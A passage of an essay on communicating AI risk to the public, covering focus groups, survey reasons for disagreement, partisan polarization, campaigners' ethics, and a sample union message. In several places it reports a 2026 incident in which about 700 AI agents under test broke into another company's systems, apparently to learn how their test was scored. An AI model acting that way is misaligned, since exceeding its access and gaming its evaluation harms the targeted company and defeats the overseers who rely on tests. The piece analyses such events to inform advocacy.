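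The evidence is weak. These were focus groups, and Engagious does not give their size. Nobody randomly assigned participants to one script or the other, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade. The firm also changed other passages, adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction and replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that it is dehumanizing. Engagious also names no sponsor in the findings, which it presents as advice on winning support for safety rules. An organization that wanted such advice presumably paid for it.

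Still, the result is plausible, because real events give people something to draw on when they imagine a risk. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that changed public opinion although its subject was extreme. They argue that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many viewers remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

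It may also lead them to imagine too much. According to METR's August 2026 investigation, about 700 agents joined the attack, and they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. That is alarming for anyone who relies on companies to contain their systems, but it falls far short of showing that AI could kill everyone.

### Who delivers the warning

AI executives are awkward messengers because they sell the technology they warn about. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

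American voters seem receptive to complaints about the people behind AI. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the two statements with the highest net agreement was that AI was helping to install "a rich and powerful elite". Voters were split on the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that AI is possibly the best thing civilization has ever created, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. The statement about the elite combined several claims, so voters may have been agreeing with any of them. Messages about inequality did poorly in Seismic's test, which suggests that people can agree with a complaint without feeling moved to act on it.

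Some campaigners suspect that audiences ignore warnings about AI because most of the people who give them are white men with technical jobs. But in several surveys, women supported regulation and a pause on AI research more than men did, when they might be expected to take the risk less seriously if the campaigners were right. Researchers would have to show people the same text under different names to test the idea properly.

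People who are not famous may matter more than those who are. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s in which voters took many of their opinions from respected people in their own communities. This fits Geiger and Swim's finding that students' willingness to speak depended on what they thought their classmates believed. A shop steward or a pastor might therefore persuade people whom Altman can't, although no experiment on AI has tested this.

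### Reasons people give for disagreeing

In 2023, researchers asked Americans about the statement, signed by Altman and many scientists, that calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 31% disagreed. The researchers asked them why and sorted their answers, some of which gave more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
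| --- | --- |
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

People may have given the most common reason largely because of how the statement was worded. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous, but less dangerous than nuclear war, could disagree with the statement and still support strict rules. Among younger respondents, 43% said other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of older ones, and many of them had climate change in mind. The sample was only a few hundred people, so this difference needs checking.

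"Not yet" is a stranger objection, because the statement doesn't claim that today's AI could cause extinction. Some of these respondents may have believed there would be time to react later, which can be a sensible reason to wait, but others may not have considered whether there would be.

None of the categories describes a wish to avoid the subject. People who reject a warning because it upsets them may not realize that is why, or may prefer to give a more respectable reason, so the answers can't rule out strategic ignorance. But a campaigner could answer most of the stated reasons with evidence or a better explanation, for example of how a program without a body might still do harm.

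### Keeping AI from splitting the parties

Climate campaigners lost many Republicans despite strong evidence. Seth Herd, who studied cognitive biases before he turned to AI safety, worries in *AI scares and changing public beliefs* that the same could happen with AGI. He reproduces data from Deborah Guber's 2013 study of party polarization over global warming. He writes that half of the public became substantially more skeptical that humans were causing climate change, even as the evidence grew and experts came to agree.

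Herd thinks that people gain socially by sharing the beliefs of those around them, and so find it easier to think of arguments for those beliefs. He doesn't think they simply react against facts. He recommends that campaigners show respect, avoid pressing people for a quick answer and admit uncertainty. He thinks there is still time, because most people's views about AGI are not yet strong and don't follow party lines.

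The climate data show a split but don't establish that forceful arguments caused it. Party leaders and the affected industries also took sides during those years, and some Republicans may have dismissed the problem because they disliked the proposed regulations, a tendency called solution aversion. The split might have happened even if campaigners had been polite. Herd calls his conclusions about persuasion vague and tentative.

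The evidence on AI is more encouraging. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference in how people with different political views responded to a politician's statements about AI. The pessimistic statement mostly affected people who had started out optimistic, so it brought opinions closer together. But the politician was fictitious and had no party. The same words from a real Democrat or Republican might have divided readers, and the two parties already differ on how serious AI's risks are.

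Engagious found that conservatives were wary of "more regulation" in general but more open to specific measures, such as a duty to report incidents or a way to switch off AI in a crisis. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States imposed on itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals liked the measures but doubted that anyone would enforce them, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. Advocates may therefore need to defend the same bill differently to each audience.

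Comparing AI with climate change could extend the partisan split over climate to AI. A Republican who hears that AI skeptics are the new climate deniers may conclude that AI is another Democratic cause.

### What campaigners owe their audience

An effective message can still be unfair to the people who hear it. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend stories such as Adam Raine's partly because they are vivid, but they also explain that vivid stories lead people to overestimate how common such deaths are. Campaigners who use his story or the Hugging Face break-in should say how common such cases are, or admit that nobody knows.

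Campaigners should also be open about their aims. A parent who joins a campaign for safer chatbots may be happy to hear from its organizers that they hope to use the new laws against AGI, but if she learns this from a newspaper, she may reasonably feel used.

False alarms are harder to avoid, because an honest warning will often look wrong afterward. If a campaigner correctly estimates a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, there is a 95% chance that none will happen by then. People will then remember her as mistaken if she said it would happen, but perhaps as sensible if she said the chance was one in twenty. A warning that gives a low probability is still worth making, since even a small chance of an irreversible disaster can justify a precaution.

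Exaggerating the risks may not even persuade people. Herd gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain that humanity is doomed. Yudkowsky may have careful reasons for this view, but Herd expects most listeners to decide he is crazy and get on with their day.

Some people can do little with a frightening message except feel frightened, and in the worst case they may turn to violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that most people have no real way to influence AI, and that a radicalized young man who believes everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI might see burning down a chief executive's house as the lesser evil. Campaigners need not hide a sincere belief about extinction, but they have a duty to condemn violence and to offer people lawful things to do, even if each action achieves little on its own.

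Calling critics deniers is unfair to those who have reasons, and it makes those reasons harder to learn. Herd describes a tense conversation about AGI with a close friend who works in machine learning. When he tried again and listened calmly, he learned that they mainly disagreed about timing, which they could discuss. His friend expected AGI in about thirty years, or never, and thought solutions would be easier to find nearer the time. Herd probably wouldn't have learned this if he had called his friend a denier.

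### A message, and the reasons for it

Suppose the payroll clerk's union wants to tell its members about AI risk. The bill, date and number of letters in this example are invented.

> In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The research group METR found that about 700 agents took part. The agents seem to have been trying to find out how their test was scored. Nobody knows how often this will happen, and experts disagree about whether more capable systems could do far worse. On March 3 our state senate votes on a bill that would require AI companies to report incidents like this one. You can email your senator tonight in about five minutes. So far, 340 people in this district have written. One email probably won't decide the vote, but senators notice when hundreds arrive about the same bill.

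Some of these choices have better evidence behind them than others.

| Choice | Reason | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start with an event | The break-in made catastrophic risk plausible to conservatives in Engagious' groups | Weak: small groups, no random assignment |
| Cite METR, not an AI executive | Executives' warnings did not convince the conservatives | Weak, for the same reasons |
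| Admit what nobody knows | Herd thinks false certainty makes a speaker easy to dismiss | An opinion, but honesty requires it anyway |
| Leave out nuclear war and climate change | Many people who rejected the 2023 statement thought other problems mattered more | Suggestive |
| Support one specific rule | Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" | Weak |
| Ask for one quick act | Fear appeals worked better when they recommended doing something once | Good for health, untested on AI |
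| Say how many have written | People are more willing to speak up when they think others agree | Mixed: real figures have had little effect on climate action |

The message doesn't mention extinction. If the union's leaders are worried about it, they could add a sentence saying so and giving their estimate of the risk. That might put some members off or convince them the email is worth five minutes.

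The union could find out by including the extra sentence in the message to only a random half of its members, then counting how many in each half use the link to email their senator. With 50,000 members, 125 emails from one half and 175 from the other would probably be a large enough difference to trust.
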